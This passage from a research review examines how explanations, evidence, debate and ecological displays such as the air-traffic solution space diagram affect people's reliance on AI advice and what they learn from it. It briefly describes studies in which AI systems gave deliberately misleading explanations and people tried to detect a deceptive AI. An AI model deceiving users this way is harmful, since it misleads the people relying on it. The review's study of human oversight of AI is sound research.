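Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with ChatGPT's explanations (74%), and much higher than with the claim alone (59%), but the kinds of mistakes differed. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than guessing. They also spent about as long on its wrong explanations as on its right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more thought.

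The passages came to almost 1,900 words over ten paragraphs, and people took two and a half times as long with them as with the explanation. Someone checking trivia might reasonably prefer the explanation. People who received both took the longest and were no more accurate than with passages alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was eleven points lower than with passages alone, even though most of them wrote that they had based their judgments on the passages. With only 16 people in each group, this difference is uncertain.

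The passages were useful only if the search had found the right ones. The ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge 81.5% of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the rest. One participant wrongly accepted a claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times, after finding a couple of tours in the articles and no mention of eleven. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' background experiment also had trouble deciding what missing evidence meant, but they made the opposite mistake and rejected right answers when the background was irrelevant.

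### Links beside the answer

Raters in the DeepMind study who saw only quotations and participants in Si and colleagues' study who saw only passages didn't know what the AI had concluded. In most decision support, the user does see the suggested answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed it to all participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. After the small ChatGPT study described earlier, they gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta that was right exactly half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

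| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both kinds of answer. Links on their own increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by ten points, the pattern a useful domain explanation should produce. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of that reduction.

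People opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful in general, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links were better than many that real systems provide, because all of them were genuine and most were accurate and relevant.

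Some explanations contained facts that showed the AI's answer was wrong. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered yes, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted the answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so their wrong answers may have been easier to spot for other reasons.

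Si and colleagues similarly found that when people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation overruled a wrong verdict, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. In these cases, a fact about the subject served as a domain explanation, although it appeared in an argument for the wrong answer.

### When an argument still raises accuracy

All three experiments show the same trade-off, in which the AI's argument helps when the AI is right and does harm when it is wrong. Whether it raises overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the argument adds *g* points to people's accuracy on cases the AI gets right and takes away *h* points on cases it gets wrong. The argument raises overall accuracy when the AI's own accuracy is above

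*h* ÷ (*g* + *h*).

| Comparison | *g* | *h* | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: reasoning and verdicts added to quotations | 6.7 | 19 | 74% |
| Si and colleagues: explanation instead of passages | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation added to links | 6.5 | 8.7 | 57% |

The break-even points are rough because they come from different tasks and some small groups. They also hold only if people would treat the AI's output the same way however often it was right. Still, they explain why quotations did best on the 280 difficult sentences, where the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time. They also suggest that removing the argument from a system that is right 95% of the time would usually lower its users' accuracy, even though they would catch more of its errors. As with background facts, removing the argument may still be worthwhile where errors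 are dangerous.

### Arguments for both answers

Si and colleagues tested whether showing people opposing arguments would keep them from being misled by a single argument. They had ChatGPT argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. People's accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary verdict was wrong, about the same as with passages. But accuracy fell from 87% to 73% on claims ChatGPT had judged correctly, because people had to choose between two arguments that could both sound convincing.

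One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument against it included his correct rank, fifth. The argument for it contained only the claim itself, attributed to Wikipedia. Readers can't settle a disagreement like this by comparing how well the arguments are written, but they could settle it with one line from a list of managers ranked by wins.

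The debate in the DeepMind study had a similar result. It avoided overreliance but didn't help people when the assistant was right, and the debate group's overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of the ten groups. The researchers point out that they hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides, and that the debate was twice as long as any other form of help, so some raters may have ignored it.

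### When people research the answer themselves

In a more recent experiment, evidence didn't protect people from wrong answers. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which of two possible answers was right. They then read a long answer by the language model GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. The researchers told them that the AI was usually but not always correct.

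After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But they answered only about 74% of the questions correctly, no better than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave, even though each person did roughly 16 hours of research in total.

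Participants' comments suggest that many went wrong by treating a failure to find anything against the AI's answer as support for it. One person who wrongly accepted an answer about the hearsay rule, which limits second-hand testimony in court, wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Someone who doesn't know the exceptions to the rule may read the deciding paragraph without recognising that it settles the question.

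Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. They made people less confident in the AI's right answers but not in its wrong ones. When the AI's answer was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. A model that has misunderstood a legal rule may also fail to generate the question that would reveal the mistake.

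Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but every participant saw the AI's answer before starting the research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the difficulty of the topics. Researchers could test whether a true domain explanation, such as a short, neutral statement of the relevant legal rule, would have helped.

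In an earlier experiment by the same team, from the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 people freely questioned a language model about similar topics. They answered 71% of questions correctly, while the model alone answered 75% correctly. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers, which made them less inclined to move towards the model's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong. It did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, much as in the other experiments with opposing arguments.

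Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, shorter conversations were more likely to end in a correct answer. The researchers suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody checks the model's answers, so a good combined score doesn't prove that people caught the AI's errors.

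### Small gains on a wider set of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether the DeepMind result extends beyond fact-checking. Rishub Jain, who helped lead the DeepMind study, also led this one. The 1,886 questions covered expert knowledge, factual search, long texts and deception detection. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

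On the main test, the AI alone answered 68.9% of 952 questions correctly, and the majority vote of unaided people was right 49.9% of the time. Letting the AI answer when it was confident and people answer when it wasn't gave at best 69.3% accuracy, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of all questions, so even a perfect method of choosing who should answer each question could have added only 8.9 points to the AI's accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. In the DeepMind study, people were clearly more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. Here they were less accurate, answering 28.4% of 122 low-confidence questions correctly, compared with the AI's 37.7%.

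The researchers tried two forms of help on these difficult questions. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and raised their accuracy to 38.3%, less than one question better than the AI. Most of the improvement came from people adopting right answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People also tended to favour the answer listed first, even when the other one was correct.

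The other form of help split a question into smaller ones and asked people to answer the ones the AI was unsure about. It worked better on questions that divide into independent parts, such as those requiring several facts from a web search. It didn't help people detect deception. For example, when a conversation about gardening might have included a deceptive AI, the system asked about gardening but not about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

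Xu and colleagues didn't test quotations without an argument, so their results don't contradict the DeepMind finding, but they do show how much it may depend on the task. A lay rater can compare two numbers about vitamin C, but a short quotation is unlikely to make them competent in graduate-level physics.

### What carries over to domain explanations

The best-supported lesson for domain explanations is that an argument can cancel the benefit of the facts beside it. In all three experiments that compared evidence with arguments, people did worst on the AI's wrong answers when they had its argument. In two of them, adding evidence to the argument only partly made up for this. A designer who adds a neutral definition or principle below a fluent justification should therefore not expect its full benefit. The result may differ when people can choose what to read. In *Show me the evidence*, for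 example, participants could open the evidence whenever an explanation seemed inadequate.

Designers would normally show a domain explanation with the AI's verdict but not its reasoning, and the effect of that combination is less clear. None of the ten groups in the DeepMind study saw quotations and verdicts without the reasoning, so the benefit of quotations may have come partly from hiding the verdict. The closest evidence comes from the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment and the background facts in Goyal and colleagues'. In both, people saw the suggested answer and still accepted fewer wrong ones, by 10 and 14 percentage points respectively. The two results support each other, although both involve factual questions that a single document can settle.

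The comparison is weaker because the AI helped choose the evidence. The DeepMind assistant displayed quotations from a run that had reached its majority verdict, so a different verdict could have brought different quotations. The quotations therefore fail the test for a domain explanation. They did no measurable harm, although evidence chosen this way might be expected to mislead people almost as much as an argument. The researchers had trained the assistant to look for evidence both for and against each claim and to copy it word for word, so the quotations may often have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. A system that looks only for supporting evidence, or that paraphrases its sources, might do more harm.

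If people chose the facts in advance, the selection would no longer depend on the verdict, but the facts could be less relevant. Unselected search results took raters the most time and didn't help them, and a glossary that covers a whole subject could have the same problem. As a compromise, experts could write the entries and software could select them from the question alone, before the AI answers. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

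Source evidence also settles only one case, so these experiments don't show whether people can apply a general principle to many cases. People who can't apply one may do no better than the freelancers who searched for the law of hearsay. The DeepMind raters improved over time, but through practice at finding and judging evidence. The study didn't measure whether any form of help made them learn faster.

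## Experiments on what users learn and how they perform without the AI

Someone who copies every answer from a good AI scores well but may learn nothing, so researchers have to test people again without the AI to find out what they have learned.

Learning matters especially for domain explanations because a principle about debt could help a loan officer with hundreds of later applications, including ones where the AI is wrong. A false principle could lead the officer to repeat the same mistake hundreds of times.

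### Good answers that leave little behind

In an experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. About half could use an AI assistant, which the researchers had supplied with the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three extra problems. People who had worked with the AI did worse on these and persisted less.

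*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this problem. According to *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), the students with the unrestricted chatbot had done better during practice than the students without AI.

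Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar contrast in two studies of problem-solving games (139 and 111 people). Players tended to do better on their own later if the assistant had explained the current state of the problem, and worse if it had told them what to do next. Explaining the current state resembles a domain explanation because it leaves the player to choose the move. But the result is a correlation, and struggling players may have been the ones who were told what to do next.

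The same doubt applies to the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had requested AI help did worse after the researchers removed it.

### The same fact with and without a recommendation

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina tested whether people learn from domain facts that come with an AI's recommendation. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrates, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one of eight pieces of nutrition knowledge, and each piece had three questions. The first measured what the person already knew, the second came with help, and the third tested whether the person had learned anything. Everyone answered all 24 questions, with the topics mixed together.

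The explanations were single sentences such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat." The reader still has to notice which meal contains avocado and draw the conclusion. Each sentence is about the question and mentions neither answer, so on its own it is a domain explanation. Next to a recommendation it works more like a justification, because the simulated AI was always right and the fact always supported its recommendation.

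The researchers measured improvement as a share of what was possible:

(later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score).

Someone who goes from 50% to 75% has closed half the gap to 100%, so the formula gives 0.5. If the score falls, the formula divides the loss by the first score instead. Each experiment compared one form of AI help with two versions of the task without AI, and every participant tried all three. The table gives the range across the experiments for the versions without AI.

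| What people saw | Improvement with the help | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| The same, after making their own choice (268) | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No AI; told whether they were right | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| No AI; told whether they were right, then given the explanation | 0.14 to 0.18 | 0.32 to 0.35 |

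All three forms of AI help improved people's decisions while they had it. But people who got a recommendation with a factual explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether their answers were right. People who got the explanation without a recommendation learned about as much as those who read it after being told whether they were right. A replication with at least 270 new participants confirmed these results.

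Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation aids. In one earlier study, people found their way equally well with a map that showed their position and with one that also told them where to turn. People who saw only their position learned more about the route and the area. Working out the next step requires people to process information that they can skip when given the answer.

The failure of the second design is more surprising, since asking people to decide first had reduced overreliance in earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that participants may have accepted or rejected the recommendation without connecting the fact to what they knew. If so, a design can reduce overreliance without teaching people anything about the subject.

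The comparison between designs has some weaknesses. Each experiment had different participants, mostly unpaid volunteers in the first two and mostly paid workers in the third. The replication used only volunteers, so recruitment probably doesn't explain the result. The layout might at least partly explain it, because green arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone but to the recommended meal in the other designs.

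In the design without a recommendation, people who said they enjoy demanding thinking improved more than the rest (0.39 compared with 0.26). The AI never made a mistake, so the experiments don't show whether what people learned would have helped them catch one.

Finding out the right answer may make explanations useful in many other settings. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. In studies that combined explanations with feedback on results, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. They tended to do worse than the better of the two when studies gave explanations without feedback. The studies differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback made the difference. Needing feedback would still be a problem for decisions such as loans, where the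 outcome may not be known for years.

### Usable rules and empty explanations

An explanation can also fail because it contains nothing to learn. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared explanations that stated usable rules with "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but add no information.

The 189 participants chose when made-up individuals or couples should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments for fewer years. Participants saw each person's basic benefit, current age and lifespan, and used sliders to choose the claiming ages they thought would give the largest total payout. The correct ages came from an online calculator.

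In a practice round of ten cases, everyone saw the correct claiming ages after answering. One group of 63 saw only these ages, another also read a placebic explanation, and the third also read what the researchers call an actionable explanation. For a person who should claim at 70, the placebic text said that doing so "produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable text said that the person has a long lifespan and should "file later to increase their monthly payments".

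Some actionable texts included rules that hold for any couple, such as "Spousal benefits do not increase past 67". Others applied a rule to the case and resembled justifications. But participants saw the text only after answering, so it could help them only with later cases.

Participants then took a test of ten new cases without explanations and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers measured error as the number of years between the chosen age and the correct age.

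| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ages only | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Correct ages and placebic explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Correct ages and actionable explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had read the actionable explanations came about half a year closer to the correct age than people who had read the placebic ones (*p* = 0.0025). They also came about a third of a year closer than the group without explanations. That difference was less certain (*p* = 0.07), but they earned significantly larger bonuses than that group. People who had read the placebic explanations did no better than people who had read none.

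The improvement from practice to test was similar in all three groups, at 0.43 years with actionable explanations and 0.36 with none, so most of the advantage already existed during practice. That could be because each explanation helped with the next practice case, but the groups may also have differed from the start, and the researchers didn't test them beforehand.

All three groups could also read definitions of terms such as "spousal benefits" during practice. Even the group without explanations therefore had one kind of domain explanation, so the experiment measures what rules add to definitions and correct answers. The rules helped somewhat, but even the best group was still off by two and a half years on average.

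### Satisfied users who learned less

Participants who read empty explanations were about as satisfied with the AI as those who read useful ones, with averages within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was also almost unrelated to a person's error in the test (*r* = −0.07). A company could not tell from this questionnaire alone which explanations worked.

People who agreed that the explanations had helped them understand the cases, or would help with future ones, did tend to make smaller errors (*r* = −0.32). But the two groups' average answers didn't differ significantly. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that the ratings mostly reflected how well people had done, whichever explanation they had read.

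### Explaining the mistake a person would probably make

A true rule may not cover what a particular reader doesn't know. Buçinca and colleagues tried to predict this gap in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their system explains why the AI's choice is better than the one a person would probably have made.

In one case, the AI suggested pilates to Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle enough for her, builds strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group. According to the contrastive explanation, many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but they overlook that pilates does more for flexibility.

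To produce this text, the system needs two models. One learned from an exercise expert's choices, and the other learned from the choices of laypeople working alone. The system then compares the AI's choice with the likely human choice on each factor, such as intensity or flexibility:

difference = *w* × (*g*_AI − *g*_human).

Here *w* is the factor's weight in the expert model, and *g* is how well each exercise suits the person on that factor. A positive difference is a reason for the AI's choice, and a negative one is a reason for the human choice. The explanation leaves out factors where the difference is zero.

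GPT-4 turns the result into prose and adds the facts a reader needs. If running is better than pilates for someone who wants to lose weight, the reader has to know that cardio helps with weight loss, that running is cardio, and that pilates isn't. These are domain facts, but the system picks them to support the AI's choice, so the text is a justification.

The researchers analysed results from 628 people, who chose among seven exercises. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without help, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right on ten of the 14. The researchers adjusted all the scores in the table for how well people had done at the start.

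| Group | Correct afterwards, alone | Correct with help | Accepted wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | does not apply |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who read contrasts with a predicted choice later scored eight points higher on their own than those who read ordinary explanations (*p* = 0.02), and they did no worse while they had the AI's help. People who read contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise scored 41%, compared with 47% when the choice was predicted. This suggests that predicting the likely mistake helped, though the difference was not quite significant. So the content of an explanation can affect learning even when a recommendation appears beside it, which the nutrition experiments might have cast doubt on.

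The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable than the comparison between kinds of explanation. The researchers removed participants who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help, which would make those groups look better.

People learned more but did not get better at catching the AI's errors. All the groups with help accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, these groups chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. The researchers think the design was partly responsible. Whenever the AI suggested a wrong exercise, it compared it with another wrong exercise that was even worse. The explanation could then be accurate about both exercises and still lead the reader to a wrong answer.

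Buçinca and colleagues suggest showing users only the point that people tend to overlook, for example that cardio supports weight loss, without recommending an exercise. This would be a domain explanation aimed at a predicted gap in the user's knowledge, but they did not test it.

### What people learn from a wrong explanation

In the nutrition, Social Security and exercise experiments, the researchers set out to give people true explanations. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the AI gives the right answer for a wrong reason. Its 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, and then six more alone.

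The AI's advice was always correct. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and for one group the researchers told it to write misleading ones that used real features of the building. For example, an explanation might correctly label a building Art Nouveau but cite its angular vertical lines, which are typical of Art Deco. The last column of the table shows how well participants could describe the three styles in their own words at the end, as scored by a language model.

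| Group (40 people each) | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Change from the first test (points) | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.8 | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.3 | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' results don't establish the claim in their summary that wrong explanations impaired people's "procedural knowledge", meaning their ability to do the task alone. People who had read wrong explanations scored nine points lower afterwards than people who had read correct ones, but the difference was not significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.085). The group with wrong explanations had already scored almost seven points lower in the first test, so the two groups' improvement differed by only 2.5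 points. The preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (2024), treated the same *p*-value as support for the hypothesis, but the published results section says the data don't support it.

There is better evidence that wrong explanations damaged people's understanding. People who read them described the styles less accurately than people who received only the advice (*p* = 0.046). They also scored lower than people with correct explanations or no AI, but these differences could be due to chance. Participants may have learned to recognise the styles from 12 correctly labelled photographs while picking up false ideas about what defines each one.

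Correct explanations didn't clearly help people learn either. The group that read them improved exactly as much as the group that received only the advice. This is consistent with the nutrition experiments, where people learned little from facts shown beside a recommendation.

The group without AI didn't improve, even though every participant read accurate general descriptions of the styles at the start and could reopen them while classifying the 12 buildings. Unlike the nutrition participants, people in this group had to work out which part of a description applied to each building, and they never found out whether they were right.

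### When a language model writes the domain text

These results point to a risk in systems that generate domain explanations on request. A language model can attach a false principle to a correct answer, and checking the answer does not reveal the error. Someone who confirms that the building is Georgian has no reason to question the explanation. The false principle does no harm until they apply it to a building where it gives the wrong answer, perhaps when they no longer have the AI.

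Feedback on the answer therefore doesn't protect people from a false explanation, and may make them trust it more. Removing the recommendation could make a false explanation more harmful. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, people learned the most when they got an explanation without a recommendation, but every explanation was true, so the experiments didn't test this risk. If the text had falsely said that avocados contain little fat, participants would have had no recommendation to compare it with. They might have chosen the wrong meal and remembered the false fact.

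Buçinca and colleagues limited the risk of errors in the explanations by giving GPT-4 the conclusion and the relevant factors, so it had only small gaps to fill. One of them then read the explanations and found few errors, mostly confusion over whether a character preferred indoor or outdoor exercise. They note that nobody could check a large system's output this way, and that a language model may not know enough to fill the gaps in expert fields.

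They recommend showing explanations only when the predictive model is confident in both its recommendation and its reasoning. Confidence in the recommendation alone would not be enough, since all the advice in the architecture study was right, even when the explanation was wrong. Principles that experts write in advance are safer in this respect because each one needs checking only once, whereas text that a model writes for each case needs checking every time.

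It is also unclear how long true or false lessons last. The architecture study took about 15 minutes on average, and the nutrition experiments about six. The Social Security and exercise studies also tested people straight after practice. *Verification Learning Theory* proposes a much harder test, in which people judge new claims on unpractised topics months later, without the assistant. It also describes a four-week study in which conversations with an AI improved people's judgments at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the course of the study. There was no comparison group, so the AI may not have caused the decline.

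## Simulator studies of displays that show the limits of the task

Researchers have used air traffic simulators to test displays that mark the limits of the task, the visual form of domain explanation. The marks stay the same whatever an AI recommends.

These displays are based on ecological interface design, a method that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1992 for the operators of industrial plants. It is meant to help operators deal with events that no written procedure covers. The designer first maps the work at several levels, from its purpose, through the laws and rules that govern it, down to the physical objects involved. In air traffic control, the purpose is to get aircraft to their destinations safely and efficiently, the laws include the laws of motion, and the objects are aircraft with positions and speeds. The map doesn't specify who does the work, so it applies equally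 to a controller and a computer. The designer then looks for a way to show the limits of the task on the display.

### How the solution space diagram works

Controllers have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The solution space diagram, which researchers at Delft University of Technology adapted for controllers, helps with horizontal separation. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) explains its geometry.

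The diagram is a ring around one aircraft on the radar screen. Each point in the ring stands for a heading, given by its direction from the centre, and a speed, given by its distance from the centre. The inner and outer edges of the ring mark the slowest and fastest speeds the aircraft can fly. A line from the centre shows the aircraft's current heading and speed.

Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 240 knots (nautical miles per hour). Aircraft B is 20 nautical miles further north and 20 further east, and is flying west at the same speed, so both will reach the same point in five minutes. The software finds the dangerous headings and speeds for A as follows:

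1. It draws a circle around B with a radius of five nautical miles, which A must not enter.
2. It draws two lines from A that just touch the circle, forming a wedge. Each line is at an angle of arcsin(5 ÷ *d*) to the direct line between the aircraft, where *d* is the distance between them. Here *d* is about 28, so the angle is about 10 degrees.
3. A will enter the circle if its motion relative to B points into this wedge. But controllers give an aircraft its actual heading and speed, so the software adds B's velocity, which shifts the wedge.
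4. It colours the part of the shifted wedge that lies inside the ring, and repeats the process for the other aircraft nearby.

At 240 knots, the coloured zone covers headings from about 20 degrees left of north to 20 degrees right. If an AI advises A to turn 10 degrees right, the end of the line stays in the zone, and the aircraft would pass about two and a half nautical miles apart. A 25-degree turn would move the line out of the zone and send A behind B, with about six nautical miles between them. The controller can see this without knowing how the AI chose its heading.

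In terms of the cost-benefit account, the diagram lets controllers check advice quickly, and the check is very likely to expose advice that would bring aircraft too close. The diagram doesn't pick the best of the safe options, so the controller still has to balance safety margins against delays and detours. Similar displays exist outside the laboratory. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu, a standard for remotely piloted aircraft that uses bands to show pilots which headings to avoid.

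The way a display draws the limits also matters. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* (Lyu, Borst and colleagues, 2025) compared the diagram with another display of the same control problem. People liked the diagram more, but in light traffic they responded faster and gave fewer commands with the other display.

### When the diagram and the advice share an error

The diagram is only as accurate as the positions it uses. In 2017, the Delft group reported an experiment in which some of those positions were wrong. The 16 participants were students and staff who already knew the diagram, though none had worked as a controller. They supervised an automated system and had 30 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice before the system carried it out.

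Both the advice and the diagram used positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the radar screen used a separate source. In half the scenarios, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. This made some dangerous headings look clear on the diagram, and three of the four pieces of advice in the scenario were wrong. To discover the fault, participants had to notice that a coloured zone didn't line up with the aircraft on the radar.

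All participants had the diagram, but half had a fuller version in which clicking on a zone highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its zone. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to trace the diagram back to its data, but not whether people do better with the diagram than without it.

Participants thought aloud, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if the participant identified the faulty aircraft and explained that its position was lagging. People with the fuller display made significantly more correct diagnoses when traffic came from many directions (*p* = 0.046), but there was no significant difference when traffic followed more orderly routes. Catherine Burns, whose lending simulator with Dikmen drew on the same design tradition, found in 2000 that displays that closely connected related information led to the best diagnosis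 of faults, but not the fastest detection.

Better diagnosis didn't clearly lead to better use of the advice. People with the fuller display rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference was not significant, and both groups often accepted wrong advice. Both groups also accepted most of the correct advice, so there is no good evidence that the fuller display made people reject correct advice.

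The simulator's design partly explains why participants accepted wrong advice. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received advice, so many accepted the advice to gain control of the aircraft and then did what they had already wanted to do. Others noticed a mismatch but wrongly thought the aircraft's position was off to one side, which would have made the advice inefficient but still safe, so they accepted it and adjusted the heading afterwards. The usual measure of overreliance would count both groups as having followed wrong advice, even though some participants never intended to follow it.

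Only three people rejected all or almost all of the wrong advice. Two of them had the fuller display and had discovered that it was efficient to click first on the zones closest to the advised heading, a method the researchers had deliberately not taught. The fuller display also led people to inspect more aircraft and take longer to respond in one of the four conditions, contrary to what the researchers expected. They suggest that people who can see every workable solution have more reason to disagree with a system that offers only one.

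Another Delft experiment with 16 people had a similarly unclear result. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* (Jans, Borst and colleagues, 2019) found no significant difference between two displays in how much advice people accepted or how much workload and frustration they reported. The group with the more explicit display received more short-term collision alerts.

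### Trials with working controllers

The European research project MAHALO ran trials with professional controllers in Italy and Sweden. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues) reports results for 32 of the 34 controllers, leaving out two whose data contained errors. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as 35. The Italian controllers had an average of 21 years' experience and the Swedish controllers about 16.

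The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an AI in 18 short runs, each with one piece of advice about two aircraft on course to meet. The advice imitated the controller's own earlier solutions, imitated the group's solutions, or came from a model designed to find the best route without using either set of solutions. The researchers also varied what appeared on the screen.

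| What controllers saw | What it gave them |
|---|---|
| A line for the advised heading | The advice alone |
| The line and the solution space diagram | The advice and the limits of the domain |
| The line, the diagram and a text that included the separation distance the AI was aiming for | The advice, the limits of the domain and part of the AI's reasoning |

Even the text stated only the AI's aim, not how it had calculated the heading. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, would call this operational transparency, which covers a system's solution, purpose and expected outcome. They distinguish it from domain transparency, which covers the limits of the task, and engineering transparency, which covers the system's internal calculations. The MAHALO researchers chose the diagram to put the advice in the context of the traffic problem rather than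 explain the model.

Changing what the screen showed had no significant overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, agreement with the advice and workload. If anything, controllers responded less favourably when they had more information. Westin and colleagues think this is because the extra information made it easier to compare the AI's separation distance with their preferred one. In Sweden, for example, the optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart, twice the required minimum. A controller who usually leaves seven miles may consider that wasteful, and neither the diagram nor the rules can settle the disagreement.

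The researchers divided controllers by how close their usual separation distance was to the AI's. In one Italian scenario, using the screen with the most information, the typical controller in the closer group kept the AI's distance exactly, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by about 2.5 nautical miles. The pattern is plausible but uncertain. Seven measures, three screens and four scenarios allowed 84 comparisons between the groups. Eleven were significant, when about four would be expected by chance alone, and one of the eleven went in the opposite direction.

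Personalised advice had clearer but inconsistent effects. Swedish controllers agreed with it more than with the group's solutions in one scenario and more than with the optimised advice in the other. In one Italian scenario, controllers preferred the optimised advice to advice based on their own habits. The researchers had only six examples of each controller's solutions to each conflict, and many controllers had solved the same conflict in different ways.

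Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that personalised advice with little explanation worked best, and that controllers don't need transparency as long as the system is doing the right thing. But controllers need to check the advice because they can't assume the system is doing the right thing. The trials compared different styles of advice and included no deliberately faulty advice, so they couldn't show whether the diagram would have helped controllers catch a dangerous mistake. Lower acceptance may have meant that controllers were judging the advice more carefully.

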